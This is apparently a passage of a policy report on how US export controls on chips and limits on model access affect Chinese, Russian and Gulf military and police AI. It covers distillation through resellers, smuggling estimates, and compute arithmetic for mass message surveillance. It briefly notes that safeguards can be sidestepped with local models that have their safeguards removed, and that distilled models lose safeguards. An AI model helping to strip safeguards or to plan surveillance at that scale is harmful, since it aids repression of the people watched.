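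The ban is much less effective against users who hide their identity. Proxies and resellers pass questions to American models and send back the answers, so the company sees the reseller and not the user. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee found that Chinese users and firms had kept their access this way even after American laboratories tightened their controls, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

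The accounts are hard to spot partly because each one sends few requests. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba are 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts over 45 days in April, May and June. That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day, which an ordinary programmer could easily send. Detecting the campaign requires comparing many accounts and finding that they send similar requests, pay in similar ways or switch to a new model at the same time. MiniMax, for example, reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day of its release.

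Blocking most of the traffic may not be enough either. If Anthropic had stopped 99% of the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, 288,000 would still have got through, more than 50 times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers took from o1. For a narrow skill, such as sorting posts for a censor, almost any leak provides enough data. A developer trying to match a frontier model across many subjects needs far more data, and it must come from the newest model, so good detection could at least slow them down.

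The three security agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns, share what they find with each other, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. Changing the answers may work better than blocking accounts, because a developer who notices a block can open new accounts but may train on slightly worse answers for weeks. But a company that suspects the wrong customer would be giving worse answers to a hospital or a bank without telling them. The agencies also accept that Chinese developers already check the quality of what they collect.

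The law adds little protection against this kind of distillation. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said that the American companies treat it as a breach of contract under their terms of service. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, which is why the companies lobbied instead of suing. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) also reports that a White House memorandum in June required government agencies to work with companies against malicious distillation. One Chinese legal scholar has instead proposed a compulsory licence that would let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a fixed fee, even if the owner objects.

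American companies disagree about how far to restrict distillation. In July Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers to address unlawful extraction with targeted rules and not restrict the technique itself. Both sides have a commercial interest in their positions, though that does not make either wrong. Nvidia sells chips to people who train open models, and Meta used distillation throughout the training of a model it released in August. Anthropic and OpenAI, on the other side, sell access to the closed models that others copy.

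### What a user loses by switching to a Chinese model

A police officer who loses access to ChatGPT gives up almost nothing, because DeepSeek can edit a status report in Chinese perfectly well and can run on a police server, where the officer can paste in real names. Switching to a local model with its safeguards removed may even help a campaign like the one against Takaichi, since ChatGPT refused to plan that campaign and the local model would not refuse. Anthropic has warned that distilled models may also lose the original's safeguards.

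A hacking unit could lose more, because it is racing defenders. A developer such as Moonshot or Alibaba has the most to lose, because it wants answers from the newest models in particular. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. If distillation has kept that gap from growing, an effective ban would widen it, and the PLA, Chinese police and Russian developers would get their next free model later or get a weaker one. Bans are therefore more likely to affect armies and police forces through the companies that supply them than through their own accounts.

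That makes it less important to catch every official who uses ChatGPT, and removing them all could make their operations harder to detect. OpenAI learned about the 300 operators, the forged documents and the fake obituary because one user asked ChatGPT to help edit reports. If that user had written the reports with DeepSeek on an office computer, OpenAI would have seen none of it.

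## What have limits on advanced chips changed?

Washington limits chip sales to keep Chinese developers too short of compute to build models as good as American ones. The limits have made China short of compute, although smugglers and foreign data centres have made up part of the shortfall. It is much harder to show that the shortage explains why Chinese models trail.

### Export rules since 2022

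In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China chips above certain performance levels. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed under the limits, and in October 2023 the department tightened the limits. Nvidia then produced another compliant chip, the H20. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before April 2025, when the US began requiring a licence for those too. The US dropped that restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted the imports itself.

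The Biden administration had planned something much wider. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up licensing tiers for the whole world and controlled the weights of some models as well as chips. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). (BIS is the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.)

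The licensing route that opened in December 2025 covers the H200, a chip of the same generation as the H100. Since January 2026, officials have reviewed applications one by one. They have approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the bureau pressed staff to approve sales faster.

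Few H200 chips have reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing has held them back. The first went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covers up to 100,000 chips, but most must stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

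That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, which at $25,000 each would be about 96,000 chips. Either Nvidia sold far more in earlier quarters, or it had not yet recorded most of the sales, or the stockpile is smaller than the two people said. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China.

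While it licensed exports of the H200, Washington closed other routes to advanced chips. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for these chips wherever it is based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether the rules had ever left a gap for such companies outside China.

A rule on rented chips that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply a data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or any other country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A research laboratory could manage with fewer, though a model developer needs far more. Data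 centres that already exceed the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies. In Congress, the Chip Security Act would go further by requiring exporters to verify where their chips are, but it was still a proposal at the end of October.

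### How much less compute China has

The $18 billion that Chinese companies spent on H20s bought the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s, using Epoch AI's conversion, which compares how many 8-bit calculations the chips can do per second. In the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, the manufacturer's price of an H100 was about $25,000, so the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s. By this rough measure, the limits reduced the compute the companies got for their money by more than two-thirds.

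Chinese companies lost less in running finished models, because the H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster. Nvidia also had trouble meeting demand for the H100, so they might not have been able to buy 720,000 H100s.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, runs on Chinese chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They identified the cooling units on each building and calculated how much heat these could remove, which limits how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, and three of them appeared to be running. They used Huawei's estimated sales to work out that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

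The Horinger site in China has an estimated capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of its range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The researchers found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

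The overall compute gap between the two countries is smaller than the gap between these two sites. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts US compute at about seven times China's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one.

China depends heavily on Nvidia chips to keep the gap that small. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so the total computing power Huawei produces is about 25 times smaller. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that Huawei's output is 1% to 2% of American production. If China lost all access to Nvidia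 chips, the national ratio would slowly rise from seven or nine towards 25 or more.

Huawei cannot simply make more chips because the United States also restricts what it needs to make them. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, cannot buy the advanced lithography machines that print the smallest transistors, and Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese versions to make a difference until after 2030. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor that feeds it data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. Over the same two years, however, it expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine.

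Chinese developers are moving some work to domestic chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba have committed to using more of them for inference, and Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can train very large models, but it does not show how good the model is or how much longer the training took.

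### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. They first added up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations as diverted from legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting this total for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave a central estimate of about 530,000. They then multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each handled, which gave a central estimate of about 700,000.

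The agreement between the two estimates is only weak support, because both rely partly on the same journalism and have very wide ranges. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected, and the researchers allowed for a detection rate between 10% and 80%.

Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At $25,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 128,000 chips, roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate, through Malaysia alone. Customs offices sometimes record the same goods differently for innocent reasons.

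Epoch AI found that resellers of smuggled chips may charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. For many buyers, the controls therefore work more like a heavy tax than a ban. The extra cost matters most to developers who need tens of thousands of chips.

Renting has been simpler because it was generally legal for Chinese companies to rent restricted chips abroad until the November rule. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, and that only about 40,000 licensed H200s have entered the mainland.

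Grunewald's main example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited it in late 2025, about 50,000 chips were missing. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. He also cites financing documents as evidence that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents.

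Nvidia's public position has changed too. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, after resigning as chief executive, Huang told a Senate committee he believed smuggling was happening.

Tracking the chips could make smuggling harder. In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report, CSET assessed several ways to verify a chip's location. The most cost-effective was to measure how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the reply arrive early.

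Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the method has serious weaknesses and that physical inspections would be a useful supplement. He also said that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. Location verification also cannot stop renting, since a rented chip is where its owner says it is.

### Chinese models are still months behind

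Since 2023, Chinese models have taken about seven months on average to match the performance of American models, according to Just Security. Wang estimates a lag of six to nine months for November 2026. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also mentions a possible lag of up to nine months and links it to both export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

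The two House committees that investigated Chinese models in 2026 argue that the lag has shrunk where it matters most. The House Homeland Security Committee says the assumption that Chinese models are six months behind "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. But the committees' main example, Zhipu's model, came five months after Mythos Preview by their own account.

The committees also cite the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where the US government's model evaluators work. NIST called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight (downloadable) model so far. That ranking doesn't show how far it trails the best closed models, but the comparison with other open-weight models may matter more to a hacker who cannot get the closed ones.

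None of these estimates shows what caused the lag. There is no useful earlier lag to compare it with, because the first controls came in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. American developers also earn much more revenue, as Wang points out, and attract many of the world's best engineers, including Chinese ones. The controls can add to this advantage in talent, since some Chinese researchers move to America partly because its laboratories have more compute.

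China's lag is also shorter than the compute gap alone would suggest. If better methods cut the compute needed to match a given model by two-thirds every year, a country with a ninth of the compute would be two years behind, but China is less than one year behind. Chinese developers may be concentrating their chips on fewer models, or learning a lot from American research and, through distillation, from American models. The controls could therefore be slowing them considerably while distillation hides part of the effect.

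Zhipu's record is some evidence against the claim that controls hold developers back. The company is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying it without a licence, and it reportedly trains on Huawei chips. It still produced the model that worries the committees. But it may also have used rented or smuggled Nvidia chips, or answers from American models, so one success does not show that the restrictions had no effect on it.

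Developers' own accounts suggest that the controls do hold them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness to Chinese readers, although the Chinese government welcomes complaints about foreign bans. The controls probably explain part of the lag, but nobody has shown whether they account for one month of it or six.

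### The PLA's requests for American chips

PLA units want far fewer chips than a commercial developer does. McFaul and Bresnick describe a laboratory that sought sixteen H100s in May 2025 and a unit that requested a server with H20s that July. The unit wanted to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", a vague phrase that could include weapons modelling. Another unit made a larger request in 2024, for 10 million core-hours of rented time on V100s or A100s. That would keep 10,000 processor cores busy for about six weeks, but the number of AI chips the unit would have used can't be worked out from this figure.

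These are a few of the hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware made between 2023 and 2026. Most of those McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for chips to install on the buyer's own premises.

The PLA was already buying advanced AI chips in small numbers before the export controls of October 2022. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, published a few months earlier, identified 97 AI chips sold to the PLA and found that probably none of them needed an export licence. None of the seven suppliers was on an export blacklist. Today the most advanced of these chips would need a licence, which gives police and customs officers a reason to stop a shipment.

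The limits do not stop every purchase. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. They got the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without the proper credentials. The count includes only chips named in the records, so the true number is probably higher.

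Fifty-six chips are less than 0.01% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in. Even if inspectors caught nine-tenths of all smuggling, enough chips would get through to fill every order of this size. The controls are much better suited to limiting a developer that needs 50,000 chips than a laboratory that needs 16.

Huang's claim that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips is right about some uses. A command system has to work in a war, when the United States would cut off spare parts and replacements. Chinese officers may also fear hidden functions in foreign hardware. These concerns help explain why many of the tenders demand domestic technology. The Chinese government has also issued guidance to limit Chinese AI laboratories' use of foreign chips.

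But a laboratory that models radar signatures doesn't need as secure a supply, because once it has sixteen H100s, it can use them for years whatever Washington does. So the tenders for Nvidia chips don't contradict the tenders that ban them. Nobody outside the PLA knows which kind accounts for more of its computing.

### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics of the controls, including Nvidia, argue that they give Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei more money and customers to help it improve. On this view, Washington would do better to allow chip sales to China and keep it dependent on American chips.

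According to CSET, Chinese makers of chip-manufacturing tools kept gaining market share in 2025, especially in tools for depositing material on wafers and for etching and cleaning them. But lithography remains one of their weakest areas, and they lost share in all the main categories of tools for assembling, testing and packaging chips.

The H200 sales partly tested the critics' argument. If American restrictions were driving China's effort to develop its own chips, relaxing them should have weakened that effort. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concluded in February that the sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but did not appear to be changing Beijing's push for its own chips. Since then, Beijing has left H200s waiting in Hong Kong even though Chinese technology companies want more compute, and is now protecting Huawei's market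 itself. The controls may have started or strengthened China's effort in 2022, but selling chips again has not reversed it.

Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded what it could make, Shilov reported in September (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026). More demand can't raise Huawei's output much in the short run if memory and manufacturing already limit it. But revenue from that demand can still pay for new factories and research, so the protected market could matter more in the 2030s.

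Limits on chip sales give Chinese manufacturers more customers, but limits on lithography machines and memory keep them from serving those customers. So far the second effect seems stronger. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total output until 2030, assuming the controls on manufacturing equipment hold.

### Russia and Iran compared with the Gulf monarchies

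Russia and Iran face much wider sanctions than China. Most trade between the United States and Iran has been illegal for decades. Small processors for drones still reach Russia, but neither Russia nor Iran has anything like China's data centres. Even Russia's target for 2030 is computing capacity equal to at most about 15,000 H100 chips.

V-Dem also classifies the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as closed autocracies, but the United States treats them as partners. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, under security and reporting conditions. Cottier and Bye count a chip of that generation as about 2.5 H100s, so each company can buy up to the equivalent of about 87,500 H100s. That is slightly more than they estimate Huawei has running at Horinger and nearly six times Russia's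 national target.

Both buyers are close to their governments. G42's chairman is the Emirates' national security adviser, and Humain belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, whose chairman is the crown prince. American export licences can require the companies to keep the chips away from Chinese customers, and Washington can refuse the next licence if they don't comply. It would be much harder to learn whether the Emirati or Saudi security services also use the chips.

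*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. The Emirati government could gain access to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, whoever owns the chips in it. But American officials may prefer the Gulf states to buy from Nvidia with conditions rather than from Huawei without any. For now, Huawei has few chips to spare for export, so Washington is in a strong position to set conditions.

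The four countries also show that chips alone achieve little. Neither Gulf monarchy has produced a model that competes with the leading American or Chinese ones, although both have the money and permission to buy advanced chips. They have fewer engineers and AI companies than China, and large data centres take years to build. Russian developers, who have hardly any advanced chips, adapt models that Chinese companies publish for free. Russia's access to good models therefore depends more on what Alibaba and DeepSeek can train than on sanctions against Russia.

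## Do limits on chips and models reach the army and the police?

A shortage of chips at DeepSeek or Alibaba weakens the Chinese army (the PLA) only if the army needs better models than those companies can build with the chips they have. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's commercial laboratories also slows the PLA, because the PLA adopts the country's best models, and the laboratories that build them need advanced chips.

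### From the laboratory to the PLA

Commercial companies almost certainly build China's best models. McFaul and Bresnick qualify this with "to our knowledge", since a secret military model is possible. But training one would take thousands of advanced chips and engineers that the companies also compete for, and the PLA's researchers keep adapting commercial models. Chips clearly matter to the companies, but nobody knows how much of their seven-month lag comes from chip controls.

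The PLA also asks for new models soon after their release, though its requests don't show that it uses them. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by March a unit in Anhui wanted DeepSeek's models for its cyber range.

The argument is weakest at its last step, that weaker models mean a weaker army. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted to run DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, although those chips have enough memory for the full R1, which was free to download. It may have chosen the much smaller models because they are faster and easier to adapt. A buyer that chooses not to use the best free model is probably not waiting for a better one. But a delay to R1 would also have delayed smaller models distilled from it.

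A delay at the laboratory also comes on top of the army's own delays. Suppose the PLA takes two years to choose a model, connect it to secret data and train officers to use it. If the controls delay the model by six months, officers get it after 30 months instead of 24. The PLA could make up the six months by cutting its preparation time by a quarter.

Both researchers have made this case more cautiously elsewhere. McFaul said the range of technologies in the PLA's contract awards reflected a "limited ability to really hammer or constrain" its modernisation, according to CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, calls export controls a "delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon time. He thinks data fusion, language models and decision support need advanced compute but several uses of image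 recognition do not, so stricter controls would not threaten all of China's military AI.

### Amodei's case for denying chips to autocracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is worried about much stronger AI than anything the PLA can download today. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a huge number of copies of a model smarter than human experts. A government that controlled one could command swarms of autonomous drones and get better strategic advice than any rival. It could also read all electronic communications, identify people who disagree with it, even those who have never said so, and send each citizen propaganda written for them. Today's autocrats need soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders, and Amodei fears that AI would remove this limit.

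Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and he expects the decisive period to fall within those years. Each generation of AI can also help build the next, so a small lead could grow. One objection is that other countries could defend themselves with their own drones and cyber defences. Amodei replies that these would work only if the defenders had comparably powerful AI.

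Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025, says the controls are meant to keep China from getting millions of chips and were never meant to stop "a few tens of thousands". He thought a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Newer chips count for more than one H100 each, but the estimate still suggests that smuggling is easier than he expected.

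Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they fell behind, which is a reason to check Amodei's claims but not to dismiss them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Chinese models trail by months, so the comparison holds only if the gap grows several times larger. The gap could grow that much if AI speeds up its own development and the country with more chips benefits more. The PLA's tenders don't show whether this will happen, because they concern much weaker AI. Amodei's argument could therefore justify the controls even if they don't affect what soldiers and police do now.

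### Few chips and older models

In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025), Rakesh Kumar, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, argues that advanced chips only make AI cheaper. He says developers can build and run models for face recognition, robotics and network security on Chinese-made chips. For military uses, he expects Beijing to pay whatever extra the slower chips cost. He is probably right about face recognition. But he also saw signs that the benefits of the largest models were levelling off, and the progress of American models in 2026, especially at hacking, is evidence against that.

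Critics made a similar point when the controls began. In 2022, a military commentator in Macau told the South China Morning Post that the sanctions would have little effect on arms production because China's weapons used older chips than its civilian products did. This is a good argument about missiles, whose processors engineers choose years in advance, but it is less relevant to a headquarters that wants to run a language model.

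Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories adapt to a chip shortage instead of being held back by it, and credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data. These methods help, but a developer with more chips can use them too, so DeepSeek might still have done better with twice the compute.

Recent purchases support the claim that military researchers need few chips. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an works on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the US trade blacklist since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two Nvidia H200s for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). In January its cybersecurity school had signed two seven-month contracts for servers with eight H200s each,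 to adapt models and train them by reinforcement learning.

One of those contracts cost 441,700 yuan, or about $62,000. If the university had the whole server full time, it paid about $1.50 per chip per hour. In its own accounts from early 2025, DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for the weaker H800 (*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview*, 2025). Rental prices may have fallen since then, but the blacklist does not seem to have made the university pay much extra.

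CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* explains that the earlier rules banned sales only to military users, and resellers inside China reliably supplied the military anyway. Washington therefore applied the later rules to the whole country, and stopping individual buyers is not their main purpose. When a university gets two chips, the blacklist has failed, but the country as a whole can still be short of chips.

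### Data, sensors and trust

Chinese military writers have named many obstacles besides chips. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on barriers to military AI. PLA researchers wrote 20 of them, and defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16.

Problems with data were a common complaint. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it, so other units can't use it to train their systems. China also has little combat data because it has not fought a war in over four decades. Exercises are smaller and less intense than real battles, so a model trained on them may fail in war. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label, because the enemy tries to deceive the sensors.

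Other authors described trouble combining radar, sonar and camera data, and radio links too slow to carry all the drone video. Many did not trust the software, because officers can't see why it recommends an action and an enemy can craft inputs that fool it. Bresnick adds in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA may lack staff with the right technical skills, and that its centralised decision-making may keep officers from using the software's advice.

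The articles are weaker evidence about chips than about these other problems, because nearly all of them came out before the October 2022 controls, while the PLA could still buy American chips easily. Even then, some authors complained that there was too little computing power for data fusion. Some also stood to gain from describing obstacles. The vice-chairman of a sensor industry alliance, for example, called Chinese sensors inferior and asked for state funding to improve them. Censorship, on the other hand, could have kept the worst problems out of print.

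Chips can also make up for part of the missing data. An army without combat records can simulate battles, and one without pictures of foreign ships can generate artificial images. Chinese authors call simulation slow and expensive, and more chips would make it faster. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s planned to model how objects appear to radar and heat sensors, which is one way to produce such data. But if the model of an American submarine's sound is wrong, running more simulations will repeat the error.

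### Reading a billion people's messages

Surveillance of everyone's private messages seems like it should need a huge number of chips. Suppose the police want a language model to read every message sent by a billion people, and each person sends 100 messages a day of 50 tokens each.

DeepSeek's large models divide most of their parameters into "experts" and send each token to only some of them, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes. R1 therefore uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter used takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition.

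- **Tokens per day:** 1 billion × 100 × 50 = 5 trillion.
- **Operations per day:** 5 trillion × 37 billion × 2 = 3.7 × 10²³.
- **Operations per chip:** An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40% use, that is 3.46 × 10¹⁹ a day.
- **Chips needed:** 3.7 × 10²³ ÷ 3.46 × 10¹⁹ = about 10,700.

Measured speeds give similar numbers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that a server with eight H100s read 52,300 tokens a second, so reading 5 trillion a day would take about 8,900 chips. DeepSeek's own service read and wrote a total of 776 billion tokens a day on about 1,800 H800s. At that rate, 5 trillion would take about 11,700 chips.

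The design of the system matters much more than these differences:

| Design | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| A filter with 1 billion parameters reads everything | 290 H100s |
| The filter reads everything and passes 1% to the large model | 400 H100s |
| The large model reads everything | 10,700 H100s |
| The large model reads everything on H20s | 28,000 H20s |
| The large model also writes a 200-token explanation for each message | 90,000 H100s |
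| The large model rereads the previous ten messages with each new one | 118,000 H100s |

The H20 figure uses the speed from LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), 16,500 tokens a second for an eight-chip server. The estimate for written explanations also uses measured speeds, because a model writes more slowly than it reads. The software could avoid most rereading by processing each person's messages for the day in one batch. It would then read each message only once and still have the context, but the police would get the results later.

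If smuggled chips make up a third of China's AI compute, as Epoch AI estimates, China's total is equivalent to about 2 million H100s. Reading every message with the large model would take about 0.5% of that, or roughly 11,000 H100s. At $25,000 each, they would cost about $270 million, compared with the $199 billion that one institute estimated China spent on keeping order in 2019. That number of chips is also within the "few tens of thousands" that Amodei says the controls were never meant to stop.

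The police would run out of officers to check flagged messages long before they ran out of chips. Wrongly flagging 1% of messages would mean a billion false alarms a day, and a second check that removed 99% of them would still leave 10 million. A more accurate model would raise fewer false alarms, so a limit on model quality could matter more to the police than a limit on the number of chips. The filter would also wrongly pass some messages as harmless, and these would never reach the large model.

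Video needs far more compute than text. If the large model could process images and used 250 tokens for each one, it would need about 77,000 H100s to process one picture a minute from each of 100 million cameras. One picture a second would take about 4.6 million, more than twice China's estimated total. This helps explain why camera systems use small models that turn pictures into searchable numbers. It also fits the suggestion in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* that the controls may make it harder for China to deploy models at scale, even though they have not stopped it from developing competitive ones.

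### Which uses need scarce chips?

The same kind of arithmetic separates the main military and police uses:

| Use | Compute needed | Likely effect of a chip shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A small model in the camera or on a local server | Almost none |
| Onboard targeting | A small processor on each drone | Little, unless controls also raise the price of small processors |
| Decision support | About 16 H100s for one headquarters, or 16,000 for a thousand | Slows wide deployment more than a trial |
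| Reading all messages with a large model | 10,700 H100s, or around 100,000 in a wasteful design | Makes it costlier, but does not prevent it |
| Large teams of agents | About 20,000 H800s for a million agents, and more for long tasks | Limits how many can work at once |

The figure for decision support assumes that each headquarters gets as many chips as the PLA laboratory requested. Headquarters that shared a data centre would need fewer chips, but any that lost its connection in a war would also lose access to the model.

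The figure for agents comes from DeepSeek's accounts. Its service generated about 1.9 million tokens a second, at about 21 per user. Some 93,000 users were therefore getting answers at any moment, or about 51 per H800 chip. At that rate, a million agents writing continuously would need about 20,000 chips, and the 100 million members of Amodei's "country of geniuses" would need about 2 million. R1 is far less capable than the AI he describes, and a stronger model would probably need more chips. The controls are therefore much better suited to addressing his concern than to denying a police bureau the chips it needs now.

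Better models also matter most for agents, because errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 100 steps without an error in 37% of attempts. At 98%, the figure is 13%. A model that is slightly worse at each step can therefore be much worse at breaking into a network, unless the agent detects and corrects its mistakes. The PLA has a supplier of such tools in DataExa. According to China Technosphere, the company launched MilClaw, a military version of the autonomous agent OpenClaw, in March 2026, though the launch is not evidence that any unit uses it.

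### Why is the effect so hard to measure?

The published studies of PLA tenders count requests, and those of smuggling count chips. *AI-tocracy* measured the effect of face recognition on unrest, but its data predate the export controls. None of these studies measures whether a change in the export rules affected what an army or police force could do.

The effect of chip controls on the PLA is hard to measure, partly because the rules cover all of China and leave no similar group of Chinese buyers outside them for comparison. The first controls also came less than two months before ChatGPT, which increased demand for AI, so PLA requests for chips could rise even if the controls made chips much harder to get. Stockpiles also make it unclear when buyers got their chips. When Reuters found references to restricted Nvidia chips in PLA documents, it could not tell whether the buyers had acquired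 them before the restrictions, according to the Taipei Times.

CSET identified only 97 AI chips in PLA purchase records from 2020, before the controls. Nearly all were of American design, and CSET found no public orders for high-end Chinese ones. Many later PLA tenders require domestic technology. The controls may have caused this change, but Beijing was already pushing for self-sufficiency, and Chinese chips have improved since 2020.

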